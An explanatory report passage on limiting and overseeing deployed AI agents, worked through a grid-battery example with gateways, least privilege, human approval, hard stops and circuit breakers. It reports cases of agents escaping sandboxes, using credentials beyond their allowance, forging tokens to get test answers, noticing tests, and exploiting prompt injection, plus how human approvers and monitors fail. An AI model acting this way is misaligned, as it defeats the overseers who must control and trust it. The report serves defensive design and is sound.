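Authority should also shrink as the potential impact grows. Fifty megawatts is a small error when the operator has 500 MW in reserve, but a serious one on a winter evening after a power station has failed. The gateway can calculate the limit from the reserve *R* that remains:

limit = the smaller of 50 MW and 10% of *R*

The agent may deviate from the schedule by up to 50 MW on its own when 500 MW is in reserve, but by only 20 MW when the reserve is 200 MW. A person decides on anything larger. The operator also has to decide what happens if the limit falls while the agent is already beyond the new one. Suppose the batteries are supplying 45 MW more than scheduled when the power station fails and the reserve drops to 200 MW. Forcing the batteries back to the 20 MW limit would remove another 25 MW of supply just after the grid lost the station, so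 the gateway should hold their output steady and let the control room decide what to do next.

This rule restricts the agent just when fast balancing may be most valuable. But the grid's conventional automatic controls keep working, and engineers understand how those controls fail much better than they understand how an agent fails.

Access to data and tools should be limited too. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, under which a system starts with no access and receives only what its task requires. The grid agent needs battery levels and the day's schedule, but not customers' bills or the staff directory. The Australian guidance describes an agent that installs software patches and has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions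 allow it to, even though it didn't need access to them to install patches.

Permissions also tend to stay in place after the reasons for granting them no longer apply. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. If each permission had expired after a month unless someone renewed it, the organisation would at least have had to ask whether the agent still needed it.

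### Enforcement outside the model

The easiest way to impose a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example "never move the batteries more than 50 MW from the schedule". A model usually follows such instructions, but nothing forces it to. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent may treat them as orders from its operator.

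An instruction can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four break-ins in which Claude was told it had no internet access when it did.

A gateway is a small, separate program that sits between the agent and the batteries. Suppose the batteries are 45 MW above schedule and the agent asks for 8 MW more. The gateway reads the current output from the meters, adds 8, gets 53 and holds the command for a person to approve. It uses the meters because the agent might report the output incorrectly. It doesn't take the agent's reasons as input, so a persuasive argument cannot change the result. Engineers can also test a program that compares a few numbers far more thoroughly than they can test a language model.

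The gateway has to run on a separate server from the agent, because a single flaw in a shared server could compromise both. The agent should have no login to the gateway, and the team that maintains the agent should not be able to raise the limits alone. The gateway should check permissions at every command. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a system that checks them only at start-up may keep relying on an approval that is no longer valid.

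*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises companies to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies recommend keeping a strict list of permitted network addresses, routing any traffic the agent needs through a monitored gateway, and having both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before anyone relies on them. This advice is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but the agencies note that the practices may also suit deployers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes that month's federal guidance as the government's most detailed on securing sandboxes during model tests.

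Written instructions are still useful. The same agencies ask companies to tell agents clearly what their task covers and what is out of bounds. An agent told about the 50 MW limit will send fewer commands that the gateway has to block, so staff can treat a blocked command as a warning sign.

### Direct and indirect capabilities

A list of an agent's tools can leave out much of what the agent can cause. The grid agent cannot start or stop a power station, but suppose another program uses the agent's demand forecast each evening to decide which stations to run the next day. If the forecast is 400 MW too low, that program may leave a station switched off, and the agent will have done something that requires approval without sending a command.

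A capability inventory should record what the agent can do directly and what other people or systems will do with its output. For each tool, the assessor writes down who or what receives the result, what the recipient can do with it, and who receives the next result, until the chain reaches equipment, money or the public. The inventory should also include staff, because an agent can in effect control equipment through an engineer who has accepted its advice every day for a year.

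One new connection can change the inventory completely. Suppose the operator improves the forecasts by linking the agent to its maintenance software, so that the agent can see which power lines will be out of service. The standard connector also lets the agent create work orders, and the software automatically schedules switching for any order marked urgent. Two lines feed a city that uses 600 MW, and either line can carry the full load alone. An urgent order for one line would leave the city without a spare, and urgent orders for both would cut off its power.

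Before the link, the largest disturbance the agent could cause alone was a 100 MW swing over 50 minutes. The agent can now black out a city, although the operator has not changed the model, its instructions or the gateway. These orders do not pass through the gateway. The link also exposes the agent to contractors' comments, any of which could contain a prompt injection. The Australian guidance describes a similar failure at a customer-service desk. An organisation adds an outside company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access, and an attacker who compromises the component then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

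The new connection should have triggered a fresh assessment because it gave the agent another tool. An engineer who only wants a better forecast can easily forget a written rule requiring this, so the operator should enforce it technically, for example by having the agent's software block any connector that a reviewer has not signed. In this case the reviewer would probably find a safer design. The maintenance system could export an hourly calendar of planned outages, with the comments removed, for the agent to read. The agent would get nearly all the useful information without being able to create work orders.

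### Self-modification, new agents and resources

An assessor approves a particular version of a system, but an agent that can rewrite its own instructions can become a different system while keeping all its permissions. The grid agent therefore reads its instructions from storage it cannot write to, and staff test each new version before installing it. The operator pays to use a model on its developer's servers, so the agent has no access to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

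An outright ban is harder to apply inside AI companies, where agents routinely work on training code. A company could let agents propose changes to the code but require a person to approve any large training run and any use of the resulting model. Statutory caps on recursive self-improvement would add a legal limit to these technical ones.

Memory falls between data and instructions. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, which helps them avoid repeating mistakes. But a note such as "large moves need approval, so split them into small ones" works much like a new instruction. The 50 MW total would still prevent that workaround. The operator could also delete notes after a week unless a staff member chooses to keep them.

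Some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a task. If each new grid agent received its own allowance of 50 MW, eleven of them could move 550 MW, which is more than the whole reserve. The gateway must therefore apply one limit to all of them combined. If the operator later wants helper agents for forecasting, it could allow three that have read-only access, expire after one hour and cannot create other agents. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend confining communication between agents to intended channels, and running agents on machines that the company discards after a single use. This advice would rule out channels like the message board in the Hugging Face case.

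Limits on money, computing power and accounts matter mostly for preventing loss of control, because a system would need these resources to keep running after its operator tried to shut it down. The agencies ask companies to give particular attention to any channel an agent could use to copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

### How well the limits hold

Many companies run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when a sandbox is faulty. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to behave in misaligned ways far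 less often than earlier models did.

With simple measures, the models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. Anthropic's mitigations include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses. If the 96% reduction applied to the whole range of rates, models would still reach outside in roughly one case in 75 to 125.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports related results that Anthropic published in November 2026. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The rates for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are lower than a fifth to a third, probably because they count only cases in which the model used what it found.

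The improvement since Mythos 5 is large, but 3.1% is still too high for a system that could black out a city. If each opportunity were independent, a model that met 22 of them would be about as likely as not to use at least one:

1 − 0.969^22 ≈ 0.50

Real deployments should offer such opportunities much less often than a test built around them, but the model may behave better in tests than in use. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until somebody measures that, 3.1% is weak evidence about what the model would do in a control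 room.

Limits also work poorly when they allow too much. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests with live internet access and no cyber safeguards, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default. Models also sometimes find real flaws in the boundary. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low in severity.

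These figures show that a deployer should not count on the model to stay inside a faulty boundary. They don't measure how often a well-built sandbox or gateway fails, because the testers weakened the sandbox on purpose, left a connection open or came across a single flaw. Where possible, removing a route is safer than guarding it. The grid agent can't misuse a high-voltage switch if no network path leads to the switch, however good the agent is at hacking.

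### Risks outside the boundary

Permission limits restrict actions, so they do little to stop a system from sharing dangerous knowledge. If an employee asks the grid agent how an attacker could bring down the regional network, the agent can give a good answer without operating any equipment or sending anything through the gateway. Weapons knowledge is the most serious case.

Developers deal with this risk by screening requests and choosing who gets access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Pogorelec reports that Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and that another Claude model answers instead. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked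 about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. A deployer needs to know which version it has bought, since two deployments with identical permissions could give a user very different help.

A system that stays within its limits can still cause harm by giving bad advice. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler, chief executive of the security company Darktrace Federal, says the guidance encourages caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions. The approval step does not remove this danger, because the person who approves a command may be relying on the agent's own account of the situation.

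Limits that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. Suppose 20 operators on one interconnected grid use agents built on the same model, and each agent can shift at most 50 MW. If the agents all misread a weather forecast in the same way, they could together shift 1,000 MW in one direction without any of them exceeding its limit. No operator can prevent that alone, so whoever coordinates the whole grid would have to set a combined limit.

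### The cost of tight limits

Companies use agents because they can work without waiting for people, so tight limits may remove much of the reason to use them. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes corporate security chiefs struggling with this problem. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also write that each permission makes an agent more useful but increases the possible consequences of a mistake.

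The grid agent shows how serious the objection is. Suppose solar output falls faster than expected at sunset and leaves the region 120 MW short. The agent supplies 50 MW and waits for a person to approve the other 70 MW. If approval takes ten minutes, the operator has paid for an agent but still needs the staff and reserves it had hoped to save on. The operator will be tempted to raise the limit, and after a few uneventful months raising it will look reasonable.

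One reply is that authority can grow gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate advises increasing the autonomy of cyber defence agents only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise presented its annex, launched in April 2026, as part of a way for companies to "say yes to agentic AI without losing control of it". For the first three months, the grid operator could have the agent only recommend moves and compare them with what the staff did. It could then allow the agent 10 MW, and later 50 MW.

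Giving the agent more freedom based on its track record works well when mistakes are frequent and small. If the agent misjudges sunsets, three months will include about 90 sunsets, and the batteries can correct each error within minutes. But a few months without incident provide almost no evidence about rare disasters, so a track record can justify more freedom with the batteries but not control of the high-voltage switches.

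Even raising the battery limit requires new calculations. If the limit were 100 MW from the schedule, the worst swing would be 200 MW, or 40% of the reserve. The operator would have to hold more spare capacity or accept a smaller margin, and should weigh that against whatever the agent saves.

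## Requiring human approval for high-impact actions

An approval checkpoint blocks an action until an authorised person approves it. The grid operator's gateway, for example, holds a large battery command until someone releases it. A message telling staff what the agent has just done is not a checkpoint, because they can no longer prevent the action.

### What triggers a checkpoint

A checkpoint can depend on the type of action, its size, or the elapsed time. The grid agent needs approval to start any power station, but it can adjust the batteries without approval up to 50 MW. A time trigger would suspend the agent's authority every four hours unless the control room renewed it, even if every action had been small. Time triggers catch problems that can't be seen in any single command. The Claude test runs that broke into outside systems all lasted about 10 hours or more, so a four-hour checkpoint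 would have made somebody look at each one at least twice.

Official guidance mostly bases approval requirements on the type of action. According to TechInformed, the guidance on agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners calls for human approval of actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, adds unusual behaviour as a trigger for approval, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This trigger is useful against an agent that stays just under every fixed limit.

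An action can also look harmless on its own and still complete something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The user allows the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file, so the checkpoint has to show that too.

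### Who approves, and how

Multi-party authorization allows an action only if several independent people approve it. A strict version for catastrophic-risk deployments requires three approvals, and a single refusal blocks the action. If the grid agent submits a request to shut down a power station, the gateway could send it to the shift engineer, a safety engineer who reports to the board, and a duty officer at the body that coordinates the wider grid. Each should decide without seeing the others' decisions, because a junior engineer who knows that two senior colleagues have approved is less likely to object.

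None of the three should be responsible for the deployment's commercial results. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's savings has a reason to approve doubtful requests. But independent reviewers may know less about the work, and IMDA also wants reviewers to have the expertise to evaluate the agent's proposals. The operator could use experienced grid engineers and pay them from a safety budget.

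Each approval should cover one exact command and expire quickly. Permission given at 17:40 to move 120 MW may be sensible, but dangerous at 19:10, after a power station has failed. The design by Hossain and colleagues checks the command again if any detail changes after the review. Commercial products can be less strict. In Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent. The assistant can ask again if a later command of the same kind looks suspicious.

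Approval requests and answers should travel through a channel that the agent cannot reach. The gateway, not the agent, should write each request, using the exact command and the meter readings. Approvers should answer on separate devices whose network has no connection to the agent's. If approvals went through the company's ordinary chat system, an agent that broke into it could forge an approval or delete a refusal. The break-ins of 2026 make this a realistic concern.

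The operator should also record each approver's name, what the screen showed, the decision, the reason for it and how long it took. Investigators can then tell whether an approver was careless or had the wrong information. The operator should store these records where neither the agent nor the approvers can edit them.

### The two-person rule and Article 14

The best-known precedent is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out this rule, which is meant to prevent anyone from making a mistake or acting without authorisation while alone with a weapon. It creates "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must be certified as personally reliable, have completed safety training, and know the task well enough to detect an error promptly. They must also stop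 any error at once. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touches nothing. In missile silos, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, two people have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Under the nuclear two-person rule, the second person watches the work and understands it, which is much more than someone does by tapping "approve" on a phone after reading one line. The rule also applies to people working at human speed, whereas an AI agent can produce hundreds of requests a day.

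NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes a similar control for computer systems, called dual authorization. Two authorised people must approve a command before it runs, and the organisation chooses which commands need this approval.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require people to approve an AI system's actions in advance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, halt it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. If the grid agent counted as high-risk, one well-equipped supervisor with a stop button might satisfy the article, although oversight must also match the system's risks and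 autonomy.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But recital 73 of the Act allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

| Rule | People required | Conditions on them | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
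| Nuclear two-person rule | At least two, present throughout | Certified, trained, able to detect an error | Emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon's security |
| NIST dual authorization | Two | Authorised; rotation considered | Organisation weighs the risk of delay when safety needs an immediate response |
| Article 14, high-risk systems generally | No set number; no advance approval | Able to understand, override and stop the system | None specific |
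| Article 14, remote biometric identification | At least two | Competent, trained, with authority; may include the operator | Policing, migration, border control and asylum, where law considers the rule disproportionate |
| Three-party approval (proposed) | Three | Independent of one another and of commercial results | Limits approved in advance |

### Whether people catch bad requests

The recent experiments on AI agents are discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto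 mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue."

An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify replacing most of its permission prompts with the classifier. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so 13.6% is probably lower than the share that engineers in a control room would block. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

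What the reviewer sees makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them bad. The three most relevant screens gave these results:

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Full log, with the user's original instructions | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
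| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, because the 95% interval ran from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests.

Letting users write their own permission rules may not stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such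 as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second group's rules determined which actions it was asked to approve. Some of the actions were also mild, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight. But people who choose "ask" are relying on their later judgement, which may be poor.

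Reviewers' confidence is a bad guide to how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained an error the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the error and 10.8 minutes on those where they caught it.

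In a randomised experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Refusing a request should therefore be as easy as approving it. Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval.

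Experts may be less prone to automation bias. Of the experiments collected in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found the bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Experienced grid engineers may therefore do far better than paid testers. But they might also face hundreds of similar requests, and as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

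### What three approvers add

Suppose each approver misses 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose a fifth of each approver's misses are shared, because some requests would fool anyone. Two in every 100 bad requests then get past all three people. Each approver misses another eight of the remaining 98, or about 8.2%, and those misses are independent:

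0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082^3 ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%

The shared mistakes make the failure rate about 20 times higher, and adding a fourth approver would hardly reduce it. Lowering it requires giving the approvers different information, because if all three read the same misleading summary, they will tend to make the same mistake. One could check the meters, another the calendar of planned outages, and the third could telephone the power station.

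Anthropic's experiment contains some evidence of shared mistakes, although it compares a person with a classifier. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (about 5%), so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier objected to would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone.

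The assumed 10% is also optimistic. If three approvers performed like Anthropic's testers and made independent mistakes, all three would approve about 64% of dangerous commands. At the miss rate of the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, that would fall to about 1.4%. But each person in that group also refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. If any one of three such approvers could block an action, about 37% of legitimate requests would fail. A company that finds this intolerable will pressure its approvers to say yes.

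### Keeping approvers alert

A queue limit caps how many requests one person handles in a shift. The decline after 50 prompts supports a limit, but even the fresh testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, so a short queue is not enough by itself. The operator should also limit how many requests the agents can submit, or a dangerous one could arrive among hundreds of trivial ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that the problem grows with the number of agents.

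Reviewers can also shorten the queue by approving a whole plan instead of each step, as some of the products covered in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) allow. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, but they are at least reading them. Once a reviewer approves a plan, the gateway has to block any step outside it.

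NIST suggests rotating people through the approver's role to make collusion harder. Rotation could also limit fatigue, and engineers who spend part of each week running the grid manually will keep the skills they need to judge the agent's requests. But a newcomer may not know what happened an hour earlier, so the three approvers should not all change at once. None of the experiments above tested rotation.

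In a planted test, the operator inserts a request that it knows to be bad and sets the gateway to block it whatever the approvers answer. This measures how often they catch such requests. An approver would have to catch 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 10%, because someone who missed 10% would manage that less than 5% of the time:

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

At one test a week, that takes almost seven months. IMDA suggests tracking refusal rates and response times as well, which is quicker but harder to interpret. An approver who never refuses may be inattentive, or the agent may be making good requests.

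Planted tests might also keep people attentive, but perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after an obvious failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the programmers did no better overall after an obvious failure than before it. The tests are more useful for deciding how much to rely on human approval. If approvers miss too many of them, the operator should move the most dangerous actions to the list of things the agent may never do.

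### When approval is too slow

Careful review takes a lot of staff time. If the agents make 600 requests a day and each takes three minutes to review, one approver per request means 30 hours of work a day. Requiring three approvers per request raises that to 90 hours. If each person could review no more than 50 requests a day, the operator would need 36 people on duty every day. Cutting the review time to the 33 seconds that volunteers took with the best screen would reduce the total to about 17 hours, but those volunteers missed too many bad requests.

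Sending people fewer requests makes more sense. If fixed limits and automatic checks handled 570 of the 600, the other 30 would take the three approvers four and a half hours in total. The operator would have to keep the automatic checks from approving anything that could cause a catastrophe.

Human approval cannot prevent harm that occurs before the approvers respond, even when few requests are waiting. If three people must all approve an action and they take two, four and ten minutes, the agent waits ten minutes. A grid that suddenly loses a large power station may need a response within seconds, so automatic controls outside the AI system have to provide it. These include the grid's conventional protection equipment, the gateway's fixed limits, and a circuit breaker, which suspends the agent when it crosses a preset limit.

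People can still approve some fast responses in advance. Each morning, the three approvers could allow the agent to supply up to 200 MW for 15 minutes if a power station fails. The gateway would confirm the failure from the meters, since the agent could otherwise bypass the checkpoint by declaring an emergency. The permission would expire at the end of the day.

The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA advises denying the action by default if human supervisors can't be reached. That works for deleting a database, where waiting does no harm. On a grid that is short of power, refusing every command could cause a blackout, so the default should be to hold the batteries steady and leave the rest to the conventional controls. NIST also describes an audited override, which lets people in specified roles bypass an access control when, for example,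 lives are at risk. Each use is recorded. The agent should never be given one of those roles.

If an action is too fast for approval, too dangerous to approve in advance and impossible to reverse, the agent should be technically unable to take it. Approval works best for actions that are already slow and rare. Many power stations take hours to start, so waiting ten minutes for three engineers to agree adds little delay.

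## Building and testing a way to stop the system

Permission limits and human approval will sometimes fail, so the operator also needs a way to stop the system. A hard stop is a switch outside the AI system that a person uses to halt all its operations. A circuit breaker trips automatically at a preset limit. The circuit breaker can act within a second at any hour, but it responds only to the measurements its designers chose. A person is slower but can act on any information, including a phone call from a neighbouring grid operator reporting something odd. A deployment that could cause a catastrophe needs both, and each should still work if the other fails.

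### What a hard stop has to do

The Cloud Security Alliance's annex requires a hard stop that works from outside the AI system and finishes within 60 seconds. The stop must revoke the system's credentials, cancel its queued actions and leave it in a safe state, meaning that neither the system nor anything that depends on it causes further harm. Companies must test the stop every 90 days.

For the grid agent, pressing the switch could start this sequence:

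1. The gateway refuses every new command from the agent.
2. The gateway cancels all waiting commands, including those that staff have approved.
3. The operator's login server revokes the agent's access to data, payments and the developer's model.
4. The agent's own server closes its programs and blocks its network connection.
5. The batteries hold their output while the control room takes over the schedule.
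6. The gateway checks the battery meters and tells staff whether the output has stopped changing.

Closing the agent's programs doesn't stop commands that are already queued. If staff approved a 120 MW move at 17:58 for 18:00, the batteries would make it even if the agent were switched off before then.

Revoking credentials within a minute can be difficult. Many services issue tokens, which are signed digital passes with an expiry time. Other services often check only the signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked the token, so a token with an hour left can keep working for an hour after the stop. The operator can avoid this by issuing tokens that last 30 seconds or by having the gateway check each token against a current list.

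The agents that attacked Hugging Face had longer-lasting access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 9 July 2026 they obtained tokens valid for a year from the internal server that supplied them with software. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind, including the key that the server used to sign its tokens. They could then make their own administrator tokens, so revoking any one token would have done little to stop them. A hard stop therefore has to include replacing signing keys as well as revoking tokens.

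The annex's 60 seconds cover only the last part of the delay. If damage accumulates at a steady rate, the total is:

harm = damage per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If stopping the system then takes 60 seconds, the whole process could take 61 minutes, and halving the stop time would save only 30 seconds. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff don't respond to an alert, which would shorten the delay before the stop begins.

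### Reaching a safe state

Switching a system off may not make it safe. In an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, control rods enter the core within a few seconds and end the chain reaction. But radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat, initially about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full output. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 MW of heat would at first still produce around 200 MW, which the cooling system has to remove. When the 2011 earthquake struck Fukushima, the running reactors shut down as designed. The tsunami that followed cut power to their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

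The grid agent's safe state also depends on the charge left in the batteries. Holding their output steady avoids a sudden loss of supply, but only until they run down. If they are supplying 45 MW and have 90 MWh left, staff have two hours to find 45 MW elsewhere. The shutdown plan should give a time limit for each safe state and specify what replaces it.

### Circuit breakers

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it had no effective way to stop a faulty trading system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function,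 which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept trading. Over 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

Knight had no procedure for halting the order system, so its staff looked for the fault while trading continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began running the old function too. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

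A circuit breaker could have acted much sooner. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic $2 million limit would have tripped almost at once. A person with a hard stop that took 60 seconds to take effect would have done much better than Knight did, but about $150 million in unwanted positions could still have built up in that time.

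The US market access rule already required better controls than Knight had. Brokers must have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Most of Knight's checks came before the order system, so they could not catch a fault inside it. For the same reason, the grid agent's circuit breaker should measure commands as they leave for the batteries.

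Stock exchanges have circuit breakers for the whole market. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. If it falls 20%, they stop trading for the rest of the day. In March 2020, the 7% limit halted trading on four days.

Badly chosen limits can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause in stock trading when the market fell 5% and a full closure when it fell 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the limits. Many analysts thought the small gap between them had encouraged investors to sell before the market closed. An AI agent that can see how close it is to a limit might also change its behaviour, so the operator should hide the readings from it.

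The grid agent's circuit breaker could trip on any of these events:

- The agent tries to do something on the "never" list, such as connecting to a high-voltage switch.
- Somebody uses a decoy password that staff have planted where no legitimate task would need it.
- The gateway blocks three of the agent's commands within an hour.
- The battery meters differ from the agent's commands by more than 5 MW.
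- The monitoring system sends no signal for 30 seconds.

The last trigger applies whether a monitor has crashed or an agent has disabled it. OpenAI is adding decoys of this kind to its research systems. An honest agent has almost no reason to touch the decoys, so they should cause few false alarms.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as several agents driving one another into a harmful spiral. When an AI system deliberately undermines human control, the paper instead recommends increasingly strong measures that people authorise one at a time, because such a system can adapt to each response. The distinction is useful, but responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. At OpenAI, the agents were trying to get answers to a test, but they also worked around the company's controls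 and got back online after a repair. It would be safer to let the circuit breaker trip first and determine the kind of incident afterwards.

### False alarms

Engineers often set a circuit breaker by measuring a system's normal behaviour and choosing a limit some distance from the average. They usually measure that distance in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely the readings vary. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about 0.135% of them are more than three standard deviations above the average. But a breaker that checks every minute makes 1,440 checks a day:

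1,440 × 0.00135 ≈ 1.9

It would therefore trip about twice a day with nothing wrong, or about four times a day if it also reacted to unusually low readings. Twice a day is roughly 700 false alarms a year. If the agent has one real fault a year, staff will find nothing wrong almost every time they respond to an alarm, and may start restarting the agent without checking for a fault.

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms, but a real fault takes longer to detect. The next table is for a fault that raises the average reading by three standard deviations and keeps it there.

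| Trigger | False alarms | Average time to catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3 standard deviations | About 2 a day | 2 minutes |
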